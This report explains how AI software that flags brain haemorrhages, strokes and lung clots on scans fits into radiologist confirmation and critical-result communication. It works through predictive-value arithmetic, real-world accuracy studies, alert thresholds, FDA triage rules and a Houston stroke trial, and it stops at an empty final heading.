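# Radiologist confirmation of AI-flagged critical findings before doctors and patients are told, and review of overridden alerts

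## How a critical finding on a scan reaches the doctor and the patient

A critical finding is a sign on a scan of a condition that may threaten life or cause severe harm unless someone acts quickly. Usually a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, spots the finding and telephones the ordering physician, who requested the scan and is responsible for acting on its result. Software can now search the same images within minutes and produce an AI flag, a signal that a scan probably shows a particular critical finding. The flag often appears before a radiologist has opened the scan, so the hospital has to decide what to do with it in the meantime.

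In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Damar, Yaman and Gokdemir (2026) timed 375 emergency head CT scans at a university hospital in Mardin, Turkey. On night shifts, the software delivered its output on average 11.9 minutes after receiving the images, and the signed radiology report came 72.0 minutes after the images became available (69.4 minutes during the day). For a patient scanned at 2:00 a.m., a flag for bleeding would appear at about 2:12 and the signed report at about 3:12. The software's time covers only computation, while the radiologist's includes waiting, dictating and signing. A radiologist who sees blood may also telephone the doctor before signing, so the doctor's wait can be shorter than these times suggest.

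Somebody has to decide whether the emergency physician may be told about the flag at 2:12, whether the patient may be told then too, or whether both should wait for confirmation, which means that a radiologist has looked at the images and agrees that the finding is there. If the radiologist instead opens the scan at three, sees the flag but no blood, and disagrees with the software in the report, that decision is an override. Somebody then has to decide whether anyone looks at the scan again.

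This field deals mainly with three emergencies. A brain haemorrhage is bleeding inside the skull, which can press on the brain and destroy tissue. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) cites a death rate of 40% within the first month. A large vessel occlusion is a clot that blocks one of the main arteries to the brain and causes a severe stroke. A pulmonary embolism is a clot, usually from a leg vein, that lodges in the arteries of the lungs and can strain the heart until it fails.

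Missing a bleed or flagging one that isn't there can harm the patient. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) explains that finding blood on a head CT helps doctors select patients for surgery, and that ruling it out in a suspected stroke helps them decide who can receive a clot-dissolving drug. A false flag for bleeding could therefore keep someone with a blocked artery from getting treatment.

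### From the scanner to the signed report

A technologist performs the scan, and the images go to the hospital's digital archive, where they join the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. Much of the delay can build up here. According to *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a radiologist needs about eight and a half minutes to analyse a normal head CT and 13 to 14 minutes for one with a haemorrhage. The same paper cites an average of 5.9 hours in emergency departments between the request for a CT and the radiologist's final conclusion. That interval starts earlier than the one in Mardin, but the difference is still large, and the hour in the example above could be much longer elsewhere.

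At night, someone other than the radiologist who will sign the report often reads the scan first. In teaching hospitals this is commonly a resident, a doctor still training in radiology. A Trinity Health hospital in the United States uses an outside company to read urgent CT, ultrasound and MRI scans between 11 pm and 7 am, and the hospital's own radiologist makes the final interpretation in the morning. Some hospitals involve a fully qualified radiologist sooner. Under UC San Diego Health's *Attending Radiologist Preliminary Interpretation and Reporting of STAT and Urgent Tests* (2022), one reads certain urgent scans with the resident at any hour, including all urgent abdominal CTs from the emergency department.

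This first reading produces a preliminary report. The main American guidance on such reports is the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025. The College accepts that a preliminary report may direct immediate treatment but warns that it will very likely be incomplete. It also asks hospitals to label and archive these reports, because doctors may have based decisions on them.

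Doctors can act on a preliminary result within minutes. A risk-management lecture posted by MCEP (2022) describes a patient with an injured ankle who had images taken at 23:46. The preliminary result came at 00:28 and suggested a healing injury of the heel bone. Eight minutes later, staff recorded the decision to discharge the patient. The final report, at 07:18, described a fracture in several fragments, but the patient had already been home for hours with a splint and a painkiller.

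In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026) compared 993 overnight CT and MRI reports by residents in Nottingham with the senior radiologists' reports the next morning. The two differed in 144 cases (14.5%), and in 56 of them (5.6% of all scans) the difference could have changed treatment. About four in five of those 56 were findings the resident had not mentioned. The team reviewed the patients' notes two years later and found no documented harm. They think the prompt morning check may be the reason, but their retrospective study cannot prove it.

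The final report is the definitive record of the examination. If it differs from the preliminary report in a way that matters for the patient, the College wants the radiologist to tell the treating doctor as soon as possible and to note the conversation in the final report. A radiologist who changes a report after signing it writes an addendum, which is a dated correction or addition.

### The urgent call and the acknowledgement

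Most reports simply appear in the patient's record, where the ordering physician is expected to read them. For some findings that is too slow or too unreliable, and the radiologist has to do something extra, which the American College of Radiology calls nonroutine communication. Its parameter names three situations that may warrant it:

- The finding suggests a need for immediate or urgent intervention. The College's examples include a collapsed lung and a badly misplaced tube.
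- The finding conflicts with an earlier interpretation of the same examination, and failure to act on the change may harm the patient.
- The finding is significant and unexpected, and may not need attention at once, but would probably lead to harm if nobody followed it up.

A fresh brain haemorrhage belongs under the first heading. If a resident misses it at night and a senior radiologist finds it at eight in the morning, it also belongs under the second. The parameter does not mention AI, and the second heading is hard to apply to AI flags. If an emergency physician already knows that AI has flagged a bleed and the radiologist then finds no blood, the physician may be acting on something the radiologist now believes to be false, which is the danger the College had in mind. However, it is unclear from the text whether a flag counts as an "interpretation".

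The College accepts a telephone call or a conversation in person. It also accepts an electronic message if the system records both delivery and acknowledgement. The radiologist should document every nonroutine communication, preferably in the report or the patient's record, with details such as the date and time, the method and the recipient's name. The College's parameters are not binding law, and it describes them as educational tools and cautions against using them in litigation to set the standard of care.

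Acknowledgement matters because a message can reach a phone whose owner is asleep or off shift. UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, escalates results that nobody acknowledges. The first doctor on call has 15 minutes to respond to a notice in the electronic record. If there is no response, pages go out at ten-minute intervals to a second doctor, then the attending physician, and eventually the chain of command. An unanswered result reaches the last step after 65 minutes.

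The treating team normally tells the patient about a critical finding. The American College of Radiology allows a radiologist to tell the patient directly when the ordering physician cannot be reached quickly and the nature of the finding makes it appropriate. It also identifies two groups for whom direct contact is more natural: people who arranged their own scan, as often happens with mammography, and people sent by an insurer or employer, when the finding is serious or unexpected. In each case, a physician has interpreted the images before the patient is told.

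Patients also learn results from a portal, which is a website or app that shows their medical record. The College recommends making all imaging reports readily available to patients, and in the United States a report often appears in the portal as soon as the radiologist signs it. British guidance is more cautious. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Alerts and notification of imaging reports* (2022) recommends that the computer system hold back any report with an alert until the referring doctor has reviewed it or an agreed time has passed.

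### How fast, and counting from when

The American College of Radiology's communication parameter sets no limit in minutes. Its separate guidance, *Communication of Actionable Information*, classifies findings by whether a doctor must hear about them within minutes, hours or days, and calls for direct speech for the first class. *Develop a process for communicating results based on criticality*, a summary of these classes by the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, puts brain haemorrhage in the first.

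Individual hospitals set the actual deadlines. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which apply from January 2026 to the American hospitals the commission accredits, require each hospital to define its critical results, write down who reports them to whom and how quickly, and check how promptly it reports them. A typical policy, the University of Alabama at Birmingham Department of Radiology's *Policy for Communication of Critical Findings*, approved in 2022, gives the radiologist 60 minutes from discovering the finding. The radiologist must call or speak in person to a doctor, nurse or equivalent who is currently responsible for the patient. Telling a ward clerk or a medical student does not count. If nobody suitable answers, the radiologist escalates to the medical director and then the chief medical officer, and contacts the patient only in rare instances.

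UAB's one-hour deadline for the call starts when somebody discovers the finding, so it doesn't cover the time a scan sits unread in the worklist. UAMS's *Communication of Critical Imaging Results Policy* (2023), from a hospital in Arkansas, allows up to 12 hours for interpreting and reporting a test. If a hospital used both limits, a scan showing a haemorrhage could go unread for half a day and the call could still be on time. Emergency scans are presumably read much sooner, but the deadline for the call doesn't guarantee that.

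An AI flag comes during this unregulated period. The Joint Commission measures time from the "availability" of the critical result, which could arguably mean either when the AI flags the scan, at 2:12, or when a physician has interpreted the images. Hospital policies so far fit the second reading, which allows a hospital to meet its target while a correct flag goes unopened.

The ordinary system is less consistent than these documents suggest. *The rules of actionable reporting* (McCoubrie, 2026) describes a poll of 96 delegates at a European radiology congress in which 45% had no formal policy for alerting doctors to urgent results. This figure is only a rough guide, because a congress audience is a poor sample of hospitals. The paper also cites research in which 46% of emergency reports contained a finding in one of the American College's three urgency classes. If all of these findings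 triggered alerts, doctors would soon learn to ignore them. Hospitals that send AI flags to doctors add to the number of alerts they receive.

### Where the software comes in

*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides radiology into nine stages, from ordering the scan to following up the patient, and finds AI projects in all of them. For critical findings, the important difference is between programs that analyse images and those that analyse text.

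An image-based flag comes from the scan itself. In the product that Damar and colleagues tested, a neural network examines the individual slices of the head CT, and a further step combines the results to determine whether the examination shows a haemorrhage, which type, and roughly how much blood. No human has checked this output when it appears. The hospital can use the flag to move the scan up the worklist, in which case a radiologist is still the first person to judge the finding. American regulators classify software that does this without offering a diagnosis as triage software, or CADt. The hospital can also send the flag to the treating doctors before the radiologist reads the scan, or at the same time. The debate over confirmation is mostly about these parallel alerts.

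Supporters of parallel alerts can argue that software should not face a stricter rule than night-time preliminary reports. Doctors already act on these reports before a senior radiologist has confirmed them, and in Nottingham one in eighteen contained an error that could have changed treatment. The comparison is only partly fair, because a resident has looked at the whole scan, usually knows something about why the patient came in, and can answer the phone when the emergency physician doubts the result. The software has searched for only one or a few kinds of abnormality. The American College of Radiology also bars nurses, technologists and other nonphysicians from interpreting scans, even in a preliminary report and even under supervision, with an exception for physicians in training. The rule applies to people, but anyone who accepts the reasoning behind it will find it hard to justify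 letting an unchecked program do what an experienced technologist may not.

A report-based flag comes from software that searches the text of a report a radiologist has already written and signed. In *Large language models for pneumonia detection in radiology reports via text analysis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this kind of task, using reports from a research database. Simpler versions need no AI. In the British scheme, the radiologist adds the code word CRITICAL to the report, which triggers an electronic alert when the report is completed. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges describes one system that sends an email when the radiologist authorises the report, repeats it every 24 hours and escalates after 96 hours without a reply.

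Such software can still make mistakes, for example by reading "no evidence of haemorrhage" as a haemorrhage. But a radiologist has already reviewed the images, so the confirmation step is done, and the ordering physician can check the alert against the report in seconds. A report-based flag helps when a radiologist has reported a finding but nobody has read the report. It cannot arrive before the report is written, so it cannot help the patient at 2:12.

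The usefulness of image-based flags depends on their accuracy, which three measures describe. Sensitivity is how often the software flags scans that have the finding, and specificity is how often it does not flag scans that lack it. Both describe the software's behaviour when it is already known whether the finding is present, but an emergency physician looking at an alert does not yet know whether it is correct. The physician therefore needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct. It falls as the finding becomes rarer among the patients scanned.

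## How often an unchecked AI flag is right

The positive predictive value (PPV) of an AI flag depends on the software's sensitivity and specificity and on the prevalence, which is the share of scans that show the finding:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all scans that receive a correct flag. The denominator adds the share that receive a false one.

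Suppose a hospital runs haemorrhage software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 10,000 head CTs, 3% of which show a bleed. This sensitivity and specificity are illustrative, but close to the averages for commercial products (89.9% and 95.1%) that Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*. The software flags 270 of the 300 scans with a bleed and misses 30. It also wrongly flags 485 (5%) of the 9,700 scans without a bleed. Of the 755 flags, 270 are correct, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 36%.

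If 15% of the scans show a bleed, the same software produces 1,350 correct flags and 425 false ones, for a PPV of 76%. With these inputs, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when more than about one scan in 19 shows a bleed.

For the doctor who receives the flag, specificity matters more than sensitivity when the finding is rare. At 3% prevalence, perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV only from 36% to 38%, because it would add 30 correct flags while leaving 485 false ones. Raising the specificity from 95% to 98% would increase the PPV to 58%. Sensitivity matters more for the 30 patients whose bleeds the software missed.

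### Accuracy in real hospitals

In 2023 the US Department of Veterans Affairs was using software to detect intracranial haemorrhages in its national teleradiology service, whose radiologists read scans remotely for many hospitals. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) evaluated it on 61,704 head CTs, of which only 2.7% showed a bleed. The software flagged 1,192 bleeds correctly, missed 384 and raised 4,464 false flags, about ten a day across the service, so nearly four in five flags were wrong. Radiologists took about a minute longer to read a falsely flagged scan than an unflagged scan without a bleed, although scans that software misreads may also be harder for people to read. The software returned an error instead of a result on another 5.5% of scans, according to the study's data record, *VA National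 Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*.

That result was for version 1.0 of one product, and most later studies report better figures. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) covers a year of head CTs at Emory University in the United States. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) covers patients with head injuries in Poitiers, France. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) covers emergency patients in Geneva.

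Two other studies help separate the effect of the patients from that of the software. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compares three products on the same 3,902 scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. Only Aidoc, an Israeli company, agreed to have its product named. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage* (Zia, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022), a Melbourne study, gives separate results for emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients.

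| Study and patients | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, US teleradiology | 2.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% | 21.1% |
| Järlevi and colleagues, emergency, product A | 4.5% | 61.4% | 97.2% | 50.7% |
| Järlevi and colleagues, emergency, product B | 4.5% | 63.6% | 97.5% | 54.4% |
| Järlevi and colleagues, emergency, Aidoc | 4.5% | 90.3% | 99.0% | 80.3% |
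| Zia and colleagues, emergency | 6.3% | 82.1% | 97.0% | 64.8% |
| Chavoshi and colleagues, one year of head CTs | 6.5% | 81.5% | 97.4% | about 69% (calculated) |
| Zia and colleagues, outpatients | 13.4% | 53.8% | 92.9% | 53.8% |
| Mabit and colleagues, head injuries | 14.4% | 88.8% | 92.1% | 65.4% |
| Pedrini and colleagues, emergency | 15.4% | 84.0% | 94.4% | 73.2% |
| Zia and colleagues, inpatients | about 30% | 90.1% | 97.2% | 93.4% |
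| Damar and colleagues, emergency | 62.7% | 94.0% | 87.9% | 92.9% |

The Turkish study by Damar and colleagues has the lowest specificity in the table and almost the highest PPV. Nearly two-thirds of its patients had a bleed, which is very unusual for an emergency department, so the software had few scans without a bleed to flag by mistake. If the same software ran where only 3% of scans show a bleed, about 19% of its flags would be correct.

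Prevalence also varies within a hospital. In Geneva, 20.1% of patients whose doctors mainly suspected a haemorrhage had one, compared with 8.9% of those with a suspected stroke from a blocked artery. The paper's figures imply a PPV of about 79% in the first group and 63% in the second. Flags were therefore less reliable for the patients who might need a clot-dissolving drug.

A high PPV doesn't always make a flag useful. In Melbourne, 93% of inpatient flags were correct, but many came from repeat scans of patients whose doctors already knew about the bleed. Only 54% of outpatient flags were correct, a lower PPV than in the emergency department, even though bleeds were twice as common among outpatients. Zia and colleagues suggest that outpatient bleeds may look different, for example because they are smaller or older. However, there were only 13 outpatient flags, so the 54% figure is very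 uncertain.

All three products analysed the same scans in Stockholm, so patient mix cannot explain the differences between their results. With its Stockholm accuracy, Aidoc would have a PPV of about 70% even at the American service's 2.7% prevalence, compared with the 21% the service actually got. The choice of product can therefore matter as much as the patient mix. The Stockholm figures probably overstate accuracy somewhat, because the team excluded tumours, a known cause of false flags, and patients who had had a head CT in the previous two months. It also accepted a scan as clear without further review if both radiologists and all three products had found nothing.

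Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how accurate a tool will be at a particular hospital. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found sensitivities from 68.2% to 99.7% and specificities from 83% to 97.7%, and only about a fifth of its 32 studies were prospective. Another review, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage*, rates the certainty of the evidence as low, partly because of how the studies selected patients.

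Approval documents have the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the product used at Emory based on 93.6% sensitivity and 92.3% specificity. Only its sensitivity was lower at Emory, though Chavoshi and colleagues describe its performance there as worse. With the clearance figures, the software would have missed about 200 of Emory's 3,136 bleeds, and 46% of its flags would have been correct. It actually missed about 580, and about 69% of its flags were correct. A doctor who receives the flags might prefer the actual result because a larger share of them were correct, but a patient with a small bleed would want fewer misses.

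These studies also let us compare AI flags with the preliminary reports that residents write at night. When a Geneva resident reported a bleed, the senior radiologist agreed 97.6% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the software. On night shifts in Poitiers the figures were 94.7% and 76%, though these were based on only 21 bleeds. In Stockholm the gap was smaller, with 87.9% for the first reader, usually a resident, and 80.3% for Aidoc. An unchecked flag is thus weaker evidence of a bleed than a resident's report, at least in these three hospitals.

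AI can still find bleeds that radiologists miss. In Stockholm, Aidoc's product found 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first reader had missed, and at least one product found each of eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed. If a study uses the signed report as the reference standard, these correct flags count as false. Pedrini and colleagues had a senior radiologist check the flagged images for such cases, and found no bleed that the final reports had missed.

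### What causes false flags and misses

Fresh blood looks bright on a CT scan because it is dense. Calcium deposits, some tumours and the blood inside normal veins can look bright too. The falx, a fold of tough membrane between the two halves of the brain, can as well. Metal and thick bone can cause bright streaks, and the image blurs if the patient moves.

Thickened membranes accounted for 35 of the 101 false flags in Geneva, dense masses for 16 and image artefacts for another 16. In Poitiers, the main cause was calcium, with 16 of 46 false flags, followed by beam hardening, an artefact that produces streaks, with nine. American teleradiologists name much the same causes in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026).

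Products tend to make different kinds of errors. In Stockholm, 85 of product A's 110 false marks were on the falx or a neighbouring vein. Aidoc's product made only seven there. Product B made 23 false marks on ordinary brain tissue and another 17 with no cause that the reviewers could identify. Järlevi and colleagues note that a human reader could often dismiss the false flags easily, so confirmation may be quick in many of these cases once someone who can read the scan opens it.

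Most missed bleeds are small, thin or old. At Emory, the software found 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 mm but 75.2% of small ones. It also found fewer chronic bleeds than acute ones (66.8% against 86.8%). Old blood is less dense and so less bright. In Geneva, 19 of the 53 misses were fresh layers of blood 2 to 5 mm thick, mostly along the same membranes that caused many of the false flags. A program that flagged every slight brightness there would catch more of these bleeds but also raise more false alarms.

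Most of the bleeds missed in Poitiers were minor, although even a small bleed can be harmful. A neuroradiologist and a neurosurgeon reviewed all 11 and rated ten of them near the bottom of a severity scale. The remaining patient, an 83-year-old with a little blood in the brain's fluid spaces, stayed in hospital for four days and needed no operation.

Software can also miss an emergency that it wasn't built to detect. A haemorrhage program doesn't assess whether an artery is blocked, and a program designed for clots in the largest brain arteries may not flag a clot in a smaller branch. Accuracy studies usually don't count such cases as errors, since they test only the finding that the program covers. A physician can conclude from the absence of a flag only that the software did not detect the conditions it was designed to find.

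### Many findings on one scan

Until recently, most of this software looked for one condition at a time, but that has changed quickly for CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. In November 2025 the American company a2z Radiology AI received clearance for a program that flags seven urgent findings (*FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage*, Imaging Technology News, 2025). Its cleared products now cover 26 findings. SimonMed, a chain of more than 180 American outpatient imaging centres, announced on December 1, 2026 that it had begun running the products on live scans and would extend them to all its CT sites.

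Software that checks for more findings can catch more problems, but it also has more chances to raise a false flag. Suppose a program checks for 26 findings with 98% specificity for each, and its errors are independent. A scan with none of the 26 findings has a probability of 0.98^26, or about 59%, of avoiding any false flag, so about 41% of these scans get at least one. To bring that down to 5%, the program would need a specificity of about 99.8% for every finding.

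The 98% specificity is illustrative, not a measurement of a2z's products, but it is realistic. Aidoc (2026) reports average specificity of 98% and sensitivity of 97% for 11 newly cleared findings on body CT, which it sells together with three older ones. Under the same assumptions, those 11 alone would produce a false flag on about 20% of clean scans. The company also claims roughly ten times fewer false alerts than the best single-condition products. That would be a large improvement, but it is the company's own comparison, and a hospital would still need to count how many clean scans are flagged.

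Treating the flags as independent is a simplification, because the same problem can set off several of them. The January clearance from the FDA (2026) covers bowel obstruction, intestinal ischaemia (loss of blood supply), and injuries to the spleen, liver and kidneys. One swollen loop of bowel or one blurred image could plausibly trigger false flags for more than one of these. Aidoc also built the whole program from a single underlying AI model, which may make its errors more alike.

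If errors tend to occur together, fewer than 41% of clean scans will get a false flag, but some will get several. At one extreme, all 26 errors would fall on the same 2% of clean scans. At the other, no two would fall on the same scan, and 52% of clean scans would get a false flag. Overlap changes how the false flags are spread across scans but not their total number, which averages 0.52 per clean scan in every case.

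Each finding also has its own prevalence, and most are rare in outpatients. If a condition appears in one scan in 200, a flag from an AI with 97% sensitivity and 98% specificity is correct only about 20% of the time. A single accuracy figure for the whole program could easily hide this.

### Moving the alert threshold

These programs typically calculate a score for each scan and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false flags. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* similarly found that the most sensitive of its three AI services also gave the most false positives. Adjusting the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once, but better software can, as Aidoc's did in Stockholm.

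An FDA summary from February 2025 shows how the trade works for an Aidoc program that looks for incidental pulmonary embolism, meaning one that appears on a scan that doctors requested for another reason. Aidoc tested it on 498 scans, about half of which had a clot. Its reported PPV of 22.2% must therefore assume a more ordinary prevalence, which works out at about 2.6%. Applying that prevalence to the five thresholds in the summary gives these results for every 10,000 scans:

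| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Missed clots | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.4% | 89.9% | 243 | 984 | 17 | 20% |
| 91.7% (default) | 91.4% | 238 | 838 | 22 | 22% |
| 90.9% | 92.6% | 236 | 721 | 24 | 25% |
| 90.5% | 94.9% | 235 | 497 | 25 | 32% |
| 87.1% | 96.1% | 226 | 380 | 34 | 37% |

If the hospital moves from the most sensitive setting to the most specific one, it avoids about 600 false flags but misses 17 more clots, or roughly 35 false flags avoided for each additional clot missed. Moving from the default to the fourth setting is a much better trade, since it avoids about 340 false flags and misses three more clots. However, a test on 498 scans is too small to measure such a slight loss of sensitivity precisely.

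The right threshold depends on what the flag does. If it only moves a scan up the worklist, a low threshold is easy to defend, because a false flag takes some of a radiologist's time and a missed clot waits in the queue as it would have without the software. A parallel alert interrupts a treating doctor and may lead them to start treatment, so a false one can do more harm. A hospital could in principle use the sensitive setting for its worklist and the specific one for alerts to doctors, but even at the specific setting, nearly two in three alerts about incidental lung clots would be false.

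## Alerting doctors before a radiologist has read the scan

Much of the evidence on parallel alerts comes from strokes caused by a large vessel occlusion. Brain tissue keeps dying while the artery is blocked. To reopen it, a specialist performs a thrombectomy, passing a thin tube from an artery in the groin up to the brain and pulling out the clot. Before that, somebody has to spot the clot on a CT angiogram (a CT scan with injected dye that shows the arteries), reach the specialist, and get the patient and the rest of the team to the procedure room.

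### From the scanner to the specialist's phone

The American company Viz.ai designed its ContaCT software to bring the specialist in earlier. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics hosts as *ContaCT* (2018), describes the process:

1. The hospital's system sends a copy of the angiogram to a server. The software rejects scans that it can't analyse, such as incomplete ones.
2. The software traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends along them. If the dye-filled stretch is shorter than a fixed threshold, it sends an alert.
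3. The alert reaches a neurovascular specialist's phone, with a link to a compressed preview of the images.
4. The specialist looks at the preview and then at the full-quality images on a diagnostic viewer. If the clot is real, the specialist talks to the treating physician and mobilises the team. If not, the specialist ignores the alert.
5. A radiologist reads the scan as usual, whether or not the software flagged it.

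Viz.ai tested the software on 300 angiograms, about half of which showed an occlusion. The software's sensitivity was 87.8% and its specificity was 89.6%. For 44 of the correctly flagged scans, the radiology report recorded when the radiologist had told the specialist about the clot. On average, the radiologist did so 58.7 minutes after the scan, while the software sent its alert after 7.3 minutes. The software was earlier in 42 of the 44 cases.

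A hospital probably won't save the full 51 minutes, because the specialist still has to check the suspected finding in an alert, whereas a radiologist's call provides a diagnosis. The comparison also leaves out most of the scans, because only 85 of the 300 reports gave a notification time. The FDA accepted that this might bias the result but thought the difference was too large for bias to explain.

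If the software were equally accurate at a hospital that scans 1,000 patients with suspected stroke a year, 10% of whom have a blocked large artery, it would send 88 correct alerts and 94 false ones, and miss 12 blockages. More than half the alerts would be wrong, but a specialist who received all of them would get only about one false alert every four days.

The FDA concluded that the software posed no major risk. It reasoned that a false alert would take a little of the specialist's time without affecting the patient, and that a patient whose clot the software missed would go through the ordinary process and be no worse off. The first claim holds only if the person who gets the alert can inspect the images and recognise a mistake, and the second only if nobody takes the absence of an alert as a sign that the arteries are clear.

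### What the federal rule allows

When the FDA authorised ContaCT in February 2018, it also created the regulatory class for triage software, 21 CFR 892.2080. The rule, as published by FindLaw, covers software that analyses images and notifies "a designated list of clinicians" that an urgent scan is available for review. The software does not mark a location on the original image or remove any scan from the reading queue. It runs alongside standard care, which remains the default for every patient.

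The rule therefore permits alerts before a radiologist has read the scan. It doesn't specify what kind of clinician may be on the list, but it requires the manufacturer to describe the intended user in the product's labelling. ContaCT's 2018 labelling named neurovascular specialists and users with similar training whom the hospital had authorised in advance. Sending the alerts to every emergency physician would probably still fit the wording of the rule, but it would fall outside ContaCT's labelling.

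The rule also requires manufacturers to test how accurate the software is on its own, disclose the situations in which it may fail, and show that it provides effective triage, for example through faster review of urgent scans. The FDA authorised ContaCT based on retrospective tests and published research on the value of early stroke treatment, without a trial of whether patients did better with the software.

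### The Houston trial

A randomised trial later tested whether these alerts speed up treatment. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied Viz.ai's software at four stroke centres in the Houston area between January 2021 and February 2022. All four started without alerts and switched them on one at a time, about six weeks apart. This stepped-wedge design helps separate the software's effect from improvements that would have happened anyway. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last because it had many trainees to prepare.

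Before a hospital's start date, the software received the hospital's scans but sent no alerts. After that date, clinicians and radiologists received alerts on their phones and could view the images and discuss the patient in a shared chat. Transmission and analysis took less than five minutes on average. Many alerts arrived before the angiogram was available in the hospital's viewing system.

The trial included 243 patients who came through the emergency department and had a thrombectomy, 140 before the switch and 103 after it. Its main measure was door-to-groin time, the time from a patient's arrival to the start of the thrombectomy. The times in the table are medians, and the adjusted effects account for differences between patients.

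| Outcome | Before | After | Adjusted effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-to-groin time | 100 min | 88 min | 11.2 min shorter (4.2 to 18.2) |
| Start of CT to start of thrombectomy | 85 min | 72 min | 9.8 min shorter (2.6 to 16.9) |
| Arrival to clot-dissolving drug | 30 min | 28 min | no clear difference |
| Independent after 90 days | 32% | 42% | odds ratio 1.3 (0.42 to 4.0) |
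| Died | 31% | 13% | not reported |

Most of the time saved came after the CT had begun, when alerts and messages could help. The estimate hardly changed when the team also adjusted for any general trend over the study period, but the confidence interval then ran from half a minute to 22 minutes.

The trial did not detect a difference in how many patients could live independently after 90 days. With only 243 patients, its confidence interval for that outcome was wide enough to include both considerable benefit and harm. The FDA's 2018 summary cites an estimate that each minute saved before treatment adds an average of 4.2 days of healthy life. If that applied in Houston, saving 11.2 minutes would add about 47 days per patient, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

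Deaths fell by more than half, and the team could not clearly explain why. A gain of 11 minutes seems too small to account for such a large drop. Patients in the later group had somewhat fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery and fewer serious brain bleeds after the procedure. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both may have contributed.

The shared chat may have mattered as much as the detection. In *Workflow Improvements From Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Algorithms Are Dependent on Care Team Engagement*, Ebirim, Le and colleagues (2026) analysed 101 patients from the trial. Each additional comment per patient in the app was associated with a further 2.6-minute reduction in door-to-groin time (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 5.1). The number of users per patient made no detectable difference. The busiest hospital averaged nearly six comments per patient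 each week. This analysis can't prove that the comments saved time, since a well-organised team might both write more messages and work faster. But it suggests that a hospital won't get the full benefit just by installing the app on more phones.

### What the trial could not test

The trial enrolled only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it measured the benefit of alerts for those patients but couldn't count false alarms, where a specialist was alerted and the patient's arteries turned out to be open. It also left out patients whose clots the software missed and who never had the procedure. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* (2026), a review, reports that triage software sends false notifications in up to 20–30% of cases in routine use and warns that doctors may start to ignore the alerts.

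Each hospital also got the AI detection and the chat at the same time, so the trial can't show how much of the 11-minute difference came from each. Staff knew that coworkers could now see how quickly they responded, which Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues think may have made them work faster.

The trial's most important gap on the question of confirmation is that it compared alerts only with no alerts. It did not test a system in which the software alerts a radiologist, who checks the angiogram immediately and then messages the stroke team. If a radiologist could do that in two or three minutes, the hospital might keep most of the gain and spare the specialist many false alarms, but it might lose the gain entirely if the radiologist was busy with another emergency.

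*Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software and Its Impact* (2025), a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 15,595 patients, also found faster treatment with Viz.ai, measured by door-to-groin time. However, most of the research before the Houston trial compared a single hospital before and after it adopted the software. Stroke centres are constantly trying to shorten these times, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

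The benefit also depends on how the hospital worked before. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) studied two Catalan hospitals where remote stroke neurologists decide which patients to transfer for possible thrombectomy. It compared 129 patients transferred before the neurologists could see a different company's AI results with 136 transferred afterwards. The median time from arrival to the transfer request was 59 minutes before and 61 minutes after, with no clear difference after adjustment. These neurologists already examined the patient's first scan remotely after a phone call, so there was less delay for an alert to remove.

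Patients in the later Catalan group reached thrombectomy about 31 minutes sooner after arrival. But over the same period, the share who had a CT angiogram at the first hospital rose from 28% to 81%, and fewer needed another scan after transfer. The researchers link the faster treatment to fewer repeat scans. They found no difference in disability at 90 days.

### When doctors rely on the software too much

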